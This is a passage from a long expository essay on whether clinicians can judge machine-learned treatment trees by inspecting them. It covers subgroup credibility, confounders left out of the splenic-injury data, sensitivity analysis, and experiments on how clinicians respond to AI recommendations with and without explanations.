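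Experts can also be wrong about which patients a treatment will help most. In a trial comparing vasopressin with norepinephrine in septic shock, the investigators predicted that vasopressin would help most in severe shock. The results leaned the other way, with a relative risk of death of 1.04 in more severe shock and 0.74 in less severe shock, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.10). The doctor treating the invented 64-year-old might share the investigators' expectation and find it natural that a tree reserves vasopressin for the sickest patients.

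### How much weight plausibility deserves

That vasopressin trial is an example in the manual for a checklist known as ICEMAN. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, designed it to help readers judge subgroup claims from randomised trials. It asks five questions about such a claim:

1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
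2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a statistical test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the investigators test only a few variables, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the variable is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary thresholds?

Schandelmaier and colleagues' instrument has no separate question about plausibility. Plausibility matters mainly in the first question, where a biological reason helps if the investigators stated it before seeing the data. Schandelmaier and colleagues consider an explanation thought up afterwards much less credible, because the investigators had probably considered many. A very implausible result gets the lowest rating on that question. Indirect supporting evidence is likewise one of eleven criteria in an older list, reproduced in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*.

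The REBOA tree would do badly on most of these questions. Its developers published no predictions about which patients would benefit, and earlier studies of REBOA had conflicting results. The paper reports no test of whether the balloon's effect differs between leaves. The algorithm could choose among 24 variables, and it took thresholds such as a systolic pressure of 68 from the data. ICEMAN is for randomised comparisons, so even a perfect score would not rule out confounding. Most policy trees would fare similarly, because the method is designed to search many variables and thresholds without a prior hypothesis.

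Defenders of inspection can reply that plausibility is still evidence. Bath and colleagues, despite their five examples, keep biological plausibility among the conditions a subgroup should meet before anyone funds a second trial. Peto accepts that a subgroup analysis deserves somewhat more trust if there were good prior reasons for it and the investigators specified the analysis and the direction of the effect in the protocol. A doctor who ignored what she knew about the body when reading a tree would be discarding relevant information.

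The reply is correct, and Bayes' theorem shows how much it is worth. Suppose that a method proposes 100 splits, of which 20 are right about treatment and 80 are wrong. Clinicians find 16 of the 20 right splits plausible. They also find 40 of the 80 wrong ones plausible, because a knowledgeable person can think of a reason for many things. The probability that a plausible split is right is then

16 / (16 + 40) ≈ 29%

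A plausible split has a 29% probability of being correct, compared with 20% for all splits. Only 4 of the 44 implausible splits (9%) are correct. A clinician with limited time should investigate the plausible splits first, but if she accepted them all, she would be wrong about most of them.

The chance that a plausible split is correct depends mainly on how often wrong splits look plausible. If clinicians found only 8 of the 80 wrong splits plausible, a plausible split would have a 67% chance of being right. That rate may be realistic where medical knowledge is firm, but it seems optimistic for REBOA or the timing of vasopressin, where specialists can argue for either direction.

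If the developers instead keep adjusting the data until every split looks sensible, all 100 splits pass, and a plausible split has a 20% chance of being right, the same as without inspection. That chance would rise only if the adjustments removed some wrong splits.

Researchers could measure how often clinicians find a split plausible when it reflects only chance. They could shuffle the outcomes among the patients in a dataset, train trees on the shuffled data, and ask clinicians to judge the resulting splits mixed with splits from the real data. The more of the chance splits clinicians found plausible, the weaker their approval would be as evidence that a split is correct for that disease and treatment.

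A new randomised trial is far more informative than plausibility. Suppose researchers tested all 56 plausible splits in trials that detect a real difference 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. About 13 of the 16 right splits would pass, along with 2 of the 40 wrong ones, so a split that passed would have an 86% chance of being right. Until such trials exist, Peto advises relying on a treatment's overall effect for most subgroups and giving little weight to the result in each one. For REBOA, the only randomised estimate of the overall effect points towards harm, so the two leaves that prescribe it need better support than their resemblance to what surgeons already do.

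## Clinical facts that the model does not record

Even a clinician who could reliably tell right splits from wrong ones would be judging only the recorded variables. The fourth premise of the argument for inspection is that the model includes every fact that matters to the choice of treatment, or that the clinician can supply any that are missing. The trees for blunt splenic injury are a good test of this premise, because Panossian and colleagues list clinical facts that their database of 54,345 patients lacked.

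### Two trees for an injured spleen

The developers divided the patients into two groups by systolic blood pressure on arrival and trained a separate tree for each. Both trees use the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure). The tree for patients with higher pressure also uses the injury's grade, which ranges from 1 (a shallow tear) to 5 (a shattered spleen).

| Systolic pressure on arrival | Other answers | Recommendation |
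|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Shock index below 1.551 | Embolisation |
| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or higher, no red cell transfusion within an hour | Embolisation |
| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or higher, red cell transfusion within an hour | Splenectomy |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 4 or 5 | Embolisation |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 1 to 3, shock index 1.181 or higher | Embolisation |
| 70 or above | Injury grade 1 to 3, shock index below 1.181 | Observation |

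Suppose a man arrives after a car crash with a systolic pressure of 68. If his heart rate is 100, his shock index is 1.47 and the tree recommends embolisation. If his heart rate is 110, the index is 1.62 and the recommendation depends on whether he receives red cells in the first hour. The transfusion is partly the surgeon's decision, so she could change the recommendation from embolisation to splenectomy by ordering a unit of blood.

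The recommendation at a heart rate of 100 contradicts the guideline that the developers cite, *Splenic trauma* by Coccolini, Montori and colleagues (2017), which recommends surgery for patients with unstable circulation. It is also based on the leaf's 21 embolised patients, three of whom died. A larger sample would make that mortality estimate more precise, but it would not remove the bias if surgeons had chosen patients for embolisation because they were less ill.

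Together, the two trees would recommend splenectomy for fewer than 1% of the patients in the database, whereas surgeons performed it on 13%. Among patients with a pressure of 70 or above, surgeons performed 6,510 splenectomies and the tree would recommend none. The developers estimate that mortality in this group would fall from 7.60% to 4.97% if doctors followed the tree. Some of those operations may well have been unnecessary, but many surgeons probably operated for reasons that the database does not contain, such as a pressure that was normal on arrival and collapsed half an hour later.

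### What the surgeons knew

According to Panossian and colleagues, the database did not record whether CT scans showed contrast dye leaking from a vessel (a sign of active bleeding), blood in the abdomen, or a pseudoaneurysm (a weak-walled bulge in an artery that can burst). It also had no detailed timeline of patients' deterioration and treatment, and it held only one blood pressure reading for each patient, taken on arrival. The developers write that the missing items "could have influenced treatment decisions and outcomes", which would make them confounders.

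The most serious gap is probably how the patient's blood pressure changes after arrival. Coccolini and colleagues define instability partly by the response to treatment. They count "transient responders", whose pressure rises with fluids and then falls again, as unstable, but allow embolisation for patients who respond rapidly. Two men may arrive with the same heart rate and a pressure of 68, but after a litre of fluid one holds a pressure of 115 while the other remains at 68. The model places both in the same leaf, although the guideline would send only the second straight to surgery.

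If American surgeons broadly followed such advice, most of the 21 patients who had embolisation had already responded to treatment. Their low mortality would then be consistent with the guideline, since it would show that patients who are fit for embolisation under the guideline tend to survive it. The tree would be extending that result to patients who are unfit for it under the same guideline.

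Other studies support this suspicion. *Outcomes of Isolated Severe Blunt Splenic Injury* reports that, as expected, patients with unstable vital signs were more likely to have surgery first. Brown, Lokuhetty and colleagues (2025) found in *Splenic Artery Embolisation for Splenic Injury in Haemodynamically Unstable Patients* that unstable patients at an Australian hospital waited a median of 219 minutes for embolisation and 132 for immediate splenectomy. Patients who could wait more than three and a half hours for embolisation were probably in less danger than those who had immediate surgery.

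The choice also depends on the hospital. Across 53 Japanese hospitals, the share of patients who had embolisation first ranged from 0% to 52%, according to *Variation in the utilization of angioembolization for splenic injury in hospitals*. Hospitals with an angiography team always on call may also provide better trauma care in other ways. The American database recorded each hospital's teaching status and trauma level, which capture only part of these differences.

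None of this shows that embolisation is the wrong choice for the man with a pressure of 68. Brown and colleagues found that five of 126 unstable patients died within 30 days of embolisation, and they propose it as a primary treatment for such patients. However, they had only eight patients who underwent immediate splenectomy for comparison. All eight survived, but that result is compatible with a true mortality as high as 37%. Their definition of instability was also broader (a pressure below 90 or a shock index of at least 1), and they acknowledge that these measurements may miss transient responders. By contrast, in a 2020 study that Panossian and colleagues discuss, of 1,052 American patients with low blood pressure and severe splenic injuries, mortality was 29.7% after embolisation and 18% after splenectomy. Unrecorded differences in patients' condition could have distorted any of these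 comparisons.

### How one unrecorded fact can reverse a leaf

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. A leaf contains 200 patients, half of whom respond to fluids. Responders have a 10% risk of death under either treatment. Non-responders have a 50% risk with embolisation and a 40% risk with splenectomy. Surgeons can see who is responding, so they choose embolisation for 90 responders and only 10 non-responders, and splenectomy for the rest.

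| | Embolisation | Splenectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to fluids | 9 of 90 died (10%) | 1 of 10 died (10%) |
| Did not respond | 5 of 10 died (50%) | 36 of 90 died (40%) |
| All patients | 14 of 100 died (14%) | 37 of 100 died (37%) |
| Expected deaths if all 200 had this treatment | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Embolisation is never the safer treatment in this leaf, but its recorded mortality is less than half that of splenectomy. In the earlier vasopressin example, an analyst could correct the comparison by reading the rows for milder and severe shock separately. Here the database has no column for response to fluids, so the developers see only the row for all patients. They would label the leaf "embolisation" and report that following it would cut mortality from 25.5% to 14%, when it would actually raise mortality to 30%.

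The usual safeguards do not reveal the error. Doubly robust estimation cannot adjust for a fact missing from the records, and more data would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Panossian and colleagues held back half of their patients and fitted separate estimators to that half, which protects against overfitting, but the same facts are missing from both halves.

Adjusting for a recorded variable that partly reflects the missing one may not be enough to correct the recommendation. Suppose the database shows who received an early transfusion, and that 80% of non-responders and 20% of responders received one, whichever treatment followed. Among the transfused patients, recorded mortality would be 22% with embolisation and 39% with splenectomy. But if all of them had embolisation, 42% would die, compared with 34% if all of them had splenectomy. The leaf would still wrongly recommend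 embolisation, even though transfusion is a good indicator of the patients' condition.

A surgeon inspecting the tree might notice that it has no split on the response to fluids. This is a benefit of inspection, but it requires knowing how surgeons choose between the treatments. She could then operate on every non-responder and follow the tree for the rest, which would lower mortality to 25%. But she would be relying on the guideline for the non-responders, because the tree contains no information about them.

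The surgeon also couldn't correct the estimate for patients who do respond. If splenectomy lowered their mortality from 10% to 8%, the recorded totals would hardly change and the leaf would still recommend embolisation. She would have no reason to override it for a responder, and two more responders in every hundred would die than if they had been given splenectomy. To discover that splenectomy was better for them, she would need past patients' outcomes separated by response.

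### Confounders, exceptions and goals

A treatment tree can omit three kinds of fact, and a clinician's ability to make up for the omission differs greatly among them:

| What is missing | Example from splenic injury | Consequence | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder | Whether past patients responded to fluids | The estimates may be wrong for everyone in the leaf | Researchers, with better records or a trial |
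| An exception | No angiography team is on duty tonight | The advice may suit most patients but not this one | The clinician, by overriding it |
| A goal | Protection from infection in later life | The tree optimises something narrower than the patient's interests | Developers, by changing the outcome, or the clinician and patient together |

The same unrecorded fact can have two roles. The response to fluids confounded the records of past patients, and the surgeon can also observe it in the next one. FDA's advice that inputs should not omit material information doesn't distinguish between these roles. When defenders of inspection say that the clinician will fill the gaps, they usually mean that she will notice when a patient is an exception to the model's recommendation. A clinician who does this well may feel that she has dealt with confounding too.

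### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can't measure the effect of a fact that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strongly it would have to influence treatment choices to overturn a recommendation. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) traces to the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. It sets a limit, Λ, on how far unrecorded facts could have shifted a patient's odds of receiving a treatment:

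1/Λ ≤ [e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Here e(x) is the chance of treatment estimated from the recorded characteristics x, and e(x,u) is the true chance given both x and the unrecorded facts u. If Λ is 1, the unrecorded facts made no difference to the chance of treatment. In the invented leaf, half of the patients had embolisation, so the odds estimated from x are even. If Λ is 2, a patient's true odds could lie anywhere between one to two and two to one.

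The limit on the odds also limits how different the two groups of patients could have been. With a Λ of 2, the patients who had surgery could have died at most twice as often under embolisation as the patients who actually had it, so at most 28% of them. Averaging that with the 14% among the other half gives a worst case of 21% for embolisation. The same reasoning gives a best case for splenectomy:

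| Λ | Range for a patient's true chance of embolisation | Worst case if all had embolisation | Best case if all had splenectomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 28% | 25% |

The two columns cross at a Λ of about 2.6. Below that value, embolisation has the lower mortality even in the worst case, but above it the records can't show which treatment is better. These limits take the recorded death rates as exact, so the uncertainty would be even wider in a leaf with only 21 embolised patients.

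Whether a recommendation counts as robust then depends on which Λ is realistic. In the invented leaf, the response to fluids moved the chance of embolisation from 50% to 90% or 10%, which corresponds to a Λ of 9. Developers who had assumed a limit of 2 would have declared a wrong recommendation robust. The same confounding also has different values in different models. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) contrasts Tan's model with an older one by Paul Rosenbaum, which compares two patients with identical records. Responders had odds of embolisation of nine to one and the others one to nine, so the confounding in this leaf would have a value of 81 in Rosenbaum's model.

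*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves policymakers to choose Λ based on their prior beliefs, but describes a way to inform that choice. Researchers leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. They can then ask whether an unrecorded fact is likely to matter as much as the recorded ones.

The published splenic data allow a rough version of this check. Across all patients, about 16 had a splenectomy for every 100 who were observed. Among those who received red cells within an hour, the figure was about 96, so the odds of splenectomy rather than observation were six times as high. This comparison is unadjusted and doesn't cover embolisation, so it can't be applied directly to the leaf with 21 embolised patients. But it suggests that one fact about a bleeding patient can influence surgeons far more than a Λ of 2 would allow.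 The main text of the splenic paper reports no sensitivity analysis.

Developers can also build the limit into training. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* looks for policies that do well against a baseline, such as existing care, even under the worst confounding that the limit allows. If the limit allowed a lot of confounding, such a policy would depart from usual practice only where the evidence was strong. Surgeons could help to set the limit, since they know what influences their choice between embolisation and surgery. That would use their clinical knowledge more directly than asking them whether a shock index of 1.551 looks reasonable.

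### Broken legs and overrides

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an exception to a formula in the 1950s. A formula correctly predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see one and knows that the man is unlikely to go out.

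Surgeons using the splenic trees would meet similar cases. A patient with a grade 4 injury may also have peritonitis, which requires open surgery anyway. Another patient has a grade 2 injury, a blood pressure of 120 and a heart rate of 90, so the tree recommends observation, but her CT scan shows leaking contrast. The expert panel in *Follow-up strategies for patients with splenic trauma managed non-operatively* suggests embolisation as the first treatment for stable patients with this finding, whatever the injury grade, provided the hospital can do it readily. A surgeon who sees the scan can follow the panel's advice instead of the tree's.

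Many supposed exceptions are less clear than a broken leg. Suppose a tree gives the wrong advice to 10 of 100 patients because it lacks facts about them. A doctor recognises 8 of those 10 and overrides the advice, but she also overrides it for 20 of the 90 patients for whom it was right. The number of wrong treatments rises from 10 to 22. With only 5 mistaken overrides, it would have fallen to 7. Whether clinicians can make up for the missing facts therefore depends on how often they override correct advice.

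Studies comparing human judgment with formulas give some reason for concern. In a meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians' predictions, by 13% in the most stringent sample of studies. But those studies did not test a clinician who sees the formula's answer and departs from it only for a good reason.

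Doctors often know something about a patient that a formula doesn't include. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient to help decide who needs admission. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members had identical answers on all nine. A formula that uses only those facts must give everyone in a group the same score, but within the groups, doctors' decisions to admit were still related to which patients had a bad outcome.

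Most of the groups had only a few patients, so this first result was only suggestive. The researchers then formed seven larger groups of patients whom no tree of up to three levels could usefully tell apart, and doctors' decisions again added information. The same test could show whether doctors have information about who is in danger that a short treatment tree lacks, but not whether they know which treatment works better, which they would need to know to override the tree.

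*Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2024), a Danish study, comes closer to treatment. It examined 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012 in which doctors suspected a urinary tract infection and had to decide, about three days before the laboratory result arrived, whether to prescribe antibiotics. An algorithm predicted each patient's risk of infection from 1,557 variables, including past prescriptions and test results. The researchers could score every decision because the laboratory results later showed who had been infected.

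They compared two policies, each of which treated as many infected patients as the doctors had:

| | Change in antibiotic use | Change in prescriptions to uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm decides every case | 7.1% more | 17.9% more |
| The algorithm decides clear cases and doctors decide the rest | 8.1% less | 20.3% less |

Under the second policy, doctors decided the 53% of cases in which the algorithm predicted a risk of infection between 32% and 60%. They outperformed the algorithm most in this range, where they also did the most dipstick and microscope tests. The algorithm's data did not include the results of those tests. Doctors did worse than the algorithm at the extremes of predicted risk. Among patients who received antibiotics, only 27 of the 100 with the lowest predicted risk were infected.

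These doctors had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study does not measure overrides. But it suggests that overrides would help when a doctor has a fresh test result, which is a specific fact that the model lacks, much like the broken leg. The laboratory result also made it possible to find out where doctors' judgment was better, but no later test reveals which treatment a patient with a ruptured spleen should have had.

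Older studies of warfarin dosing did look at overrides. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, usually aiming for a value between 2 and 3. *Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* (2013) covered 53,779 patients, for whom software could suggest one of seven dose changes. When three earlier INR values were available, accepted suggestions led to better results than manually changed ones for six of the seven dose changes and equal results for the seventh.

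In New Zealand, users of warfarin-dosing software changed the recommended dose 23.3% of the time, according to a 2014 study by Harper, Harper and Hill, *An audit of anticoagulant management to assess anticoagulant control*. Doctors changed doses more often than pharmacists and by larger amounts, and the doctors' patients spent less time in the target range (67% against 75%). Users made most changes when the INR was too low, and these changes tended to leave patients with too little warfarin. The researchers think users simply believed they could do better than the software. One of the three researchers worked for INR Online, a dosing-software company.

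Neither study assigned overrides at random, so confounding could affect them as well. Clinicians may have changed the dose mostly for patients who were hard to control, perhaps because they had been ill or had missed tablets. These patients would have had worse results whatever the dose. The New Zealand pattern of underdosing is harder to explain this way because the error was consistently in one direction.

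How often clinicians override a system is weak evidence of whether its advice is sound. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (2006) cites reports that clinicians overrode or ignored between 54% and 91% of suggestions, and that nearly all of the alerts in those studies were valid. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical patient with heart failure, for whom software correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor. An experienced doctor accepts the advice after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium, and only this response is good evidence about the recommendation. A second doctor overrides the advice because she is unsure how to use the drug, and a third accepts it, as she does 95% of all recommendations.

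A hospital could learn more by asking clinicians to state which fact the tree is missing whenever they override it. Others can check a specific reason such as "contrast leaking on CT", but not "clinical judgment", and developers can add the missing fact to the data if it recurs. After a few hundred overrides, the hospital could at least see whether clinicians were supplying facts that the tree lacked.

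### Goals left out of the outcome

The splenic trees minimise deaths before discharge. This is reasonable, because Panossian and colleagues had no data on later deaths, but patients also care about what happens after they leave hospital. People without a spleen are more vulnerable to certain bacteria and can develop overwhelming infections years later, which is why Coccolini and colleagues recommend vaccinating them. Patients who keep their spleens can bleed after discharge. In studies that Panossian and colleagues cite, 1–2% of patients returned to hospital with bleeding and then had their spleens removed.

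The outcome includes neither infections nor late bleeding. Excluding infections makes splenectomy look better than it is, and excluding late bleeding does the same for observation and perhaps embolisation. Other trees use even narrower outcomes. Bokenkamp and colleagues trained the REBOA tree with death within 24 hours as the only outcome and analysed complications separately, so a patient who died on the third day, or whose kidneys failed, counted as a success.

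Omitting a goal from a model can reverse its recommendation even when every estimate is correct. Suppose that in one leaf 4.0% of patients would die in hospital with embolisation and 3.8% with splenectomy, so the tree recommends splenectomy. If a further 0.5% of patients would eventually die of infections because they had lost their spleens, and 0.1% would die of late bleeding after embolisation, total mortality would be lower with embolisation (4.1%) than with splenectomy (4.3%).

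Patients may also weigh the same risks differently. Someone who lives five hours from the nearest hospital may fear late bleeding more than infection, while someone who often travels to countries with malaria has a particular reason to keep the spleen. A conscious patient can tell the surgeon about these concerns, and the surgeon can take them into account without statistics on past patients.

To use a tree's recommendation well, a clinician has to know which outcome the developers chose and how much the treatments differed on it. The outcome is easy to find in the paper, though not in the splits. The size of the difference matters more at the bedside, but a leaf labeled "splenectomy" doesn't show it. If the difference is 0.2 percentage points, the patient's preference should usually decide, but a difference of 20 points would be a strong reason to follow the tree if the estimates were sound.

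## How clinicians act when shown a model's reasons

The fifth premise of the argument for inspection is that clinicians who see a model's logic accept its sound recommendations and reject its unsound ones. A surgeon may know that the splenic tree omits a patient's response to fluids, but she still has to act on that knowledge when the tree recommends embolisation. Researchers can test the premise by giving clinicians a mix of good and bad advice, showing only some of the clinicians the model's reasons, and counting how often each group follows the bad advice.

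### Trust, agreement and rejecting bad advice

Many studies instead measure trust, by asking clinicians what they think of a system and its explanations, or agreement, by counting how often clinicians follow its advice. These are easier to measure, but both can rise while clinicians become worse at rejecting bad advice.

Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are unsound. Doctors see them first without reasons and later with reasons:

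| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Unsound recommendations rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 70 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 70 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

When the doctors see the model's reasons, they follow more of its advice and make more correct decisions. But they also follow 16 of the 20 unsound recommendations, compared with 10 when the reasons are hidden, so the fifth premise fails. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

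A study in which all the advice is correct cannot show whether clinicians would accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance and recommend that later studies include it.

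Clinicians' approval of an explanation may mean only that it matches what they expected. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts and felt the charts fitted their clinical experience. One clinician had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most relevant variable, and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". A faulty model that relied heavily on the same marker could have produced a similar chart. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) collected ten clinicians' opinions of three explanation methods. Such opinions can help designers, but they don't show which method would help a doctor catch an error.

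### Sepsis advice with and without reasons

Two studies from 2023 used the AI Clinician, the reinforcement-learning system for sepsis, to see how advice and explanations affect treatment decisions. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each, working from records on a computer. The first four patients were for practice. For the other 12, the doctors worked under four conditions, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions:

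| What the doctor saw besides the record | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 ml per hour (p = 0.87) | 0.04 micrograms per kg per minute (p = 0.20) |
| The AI's suggested doses | 90 ml per hour (p = 0.002) | 0.05 micrograms (p = 0.01) |
| The AI's suggested doses and five variables as an explanation | 85 ml per hour (p = 0.007) | 0.05 micrograms (p = 0.002) |

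The figures include changes in either direction, so part of each figure probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The AI's suggestions clearly influenced prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase their influence.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Average doses moved about as far with the explanation as without it, although implausible reasons should make doctors more cautious if the argument for inspection is right. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommended doses alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. Alternatively, the doctors may have decided early in the series of cases whether to use the list at all.

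In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using the AI Clinician to make decisions about real patient cases. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and made them see the AI as more useful, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

Some clinicians ignored the AI throughout, while others took at least part of its advice in every decision. A third group either followed or overrode each recommendation. The rest "negotiated" by following one part of a recommendation and adjusting, rejecting or delaying another.

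Clinicians who negotiate with a recommendation follow only part of it, whereas the fifth premise assumes that they accept or reject it whole. Suppose the AI Clinician recommends a litre of fluid and a low dose of vasopressor, and the doctor gives the vasopressor with only a quarter of the fluid. The estimate behind the recommendation was for the two recommended doses together. Her combination may be better, perhaps because she has noticed fluid in the patient's lungs, or it may leave the patient with too little of both treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that partial reliance could change how well treatments work in ways nobody has yet determined. Evidence that a policy works when doctors follow it completely would therefore not show that it works when they follow only part of it.

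### When the advice is wrong

Neither sepsis study could measure whether doctors rejected bad advice, because nobody knew the right doses for these patients. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by inventing the patients and the advice. Five experts in psychiatric drugs graded 24 antidepressants for each of five patients with depression, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The researchers then recruited 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug in 17 cases.

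Five of the cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers presented as a machine-learning model's output. Eight recommendations were correct and four were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

The researchers also varied the explanation. An empty explanation stated only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes. A more informative one listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. Another gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The clinicians' average scores were:

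| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 across all 12 cases with advice. Following every recommendation would have given them 0.667. Correct advice did not significantly raise their scores, and wrong advice significantly lowered them, so they did not meet either half of the fifth premise. Their confidence in their choices was almost the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

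Clinicians scored worst when wrong advice came with four facts from the patient's history, the only explanation with which they scored significantly lower than they did without advice. The differences between explanations were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the four facts made wrong advice more persuasive than it would have been alone. Clinicians given these explanations still made worse choices when the advice was wrong. Scores fell least with the prescribing rules, the explanation most like a tree's splits, but the smaller drop could be due to chance.

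The clinicians' low scores without advice are a reason for caution. The task may have been hard, the experts' grades may have been only one defensible view, or some participants may have taken little care. Jacobs and colleagues recruited the clinicians partly through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the advice as more helpful. As with the sepsis doctors, their reports about the system poorly predicted how they used it.

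*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested wrong diagnostic advice in a larger experiment. Clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients whose lungs were suddenly failing, and had to consider pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

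Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2023) summary of the study. If anything, a biased diagnosis should be easier to catch than a biased treatment policy, because clinicians can compare the diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and images.

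Clinicians also sometimes fail to supply a fact that the model lacks. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of CORONET, an online tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. The researchers asked 23 health professionals to decide ten invented cases. The tool displayed a recommendation and a score for every case, and for the last five it also showed a plot of past patients and a SHAP chart of the variables behind the score.

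The tool considers only how severe COVID-19 is likely to become, so the researchers included one patient in each set of five cases whom it would wrongly send home. One of them, Daniel, had poor kidney function and a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy he had received three days earlier. The other, Christine, also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. The researchers expected participants to recognise these emergencies and override the tool, much as an observer should override a prediction about the man with a broken leg.

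In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, 15 of the 23 participants (65%) wrongly discharged Daniel and 11 (48%) wrongly discharged Christine, two patients for whom the tool's recommendation was wrong. When the tool was right, an average of about 88% made the correct decision. Wysocki and colleagues attribute the errors to automation bias, but they did not test how many participants would have discharged the two patients without the tool. The lower error rate for Christine can't be credited to the explanation, because the two patients differed and everyone saw them in the same order.

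Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds per case with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 seconds without it, although this difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the explanations encouraged people to quickly accept whatever confirmed their first impression. Practice could also account for the faster decisions, because the cases with explanations always came last.

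Doctors who notice bad advice don't necessarily use the explanation to check it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe. This suggests that they weren't using the explanations to check the advice, though they could still have rejected it from their own knowledge.

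### Seeing the workings of a simple model

A list of variables leaves out much of a model's logic, so a readable tree might protect doctors even though the list did not. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that people could follow from input to output. The 3,800 participants were members of the public, who used a simple formula to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

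The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The others saw predictions from a formula that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and some of them could also see the formula itself. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary ones.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

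The last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people could spot a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overvalued the apartment. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to its prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

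The researchers made up that apartment, but they also used a real apartment that had been sold, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula were less accurate than people who didn't.

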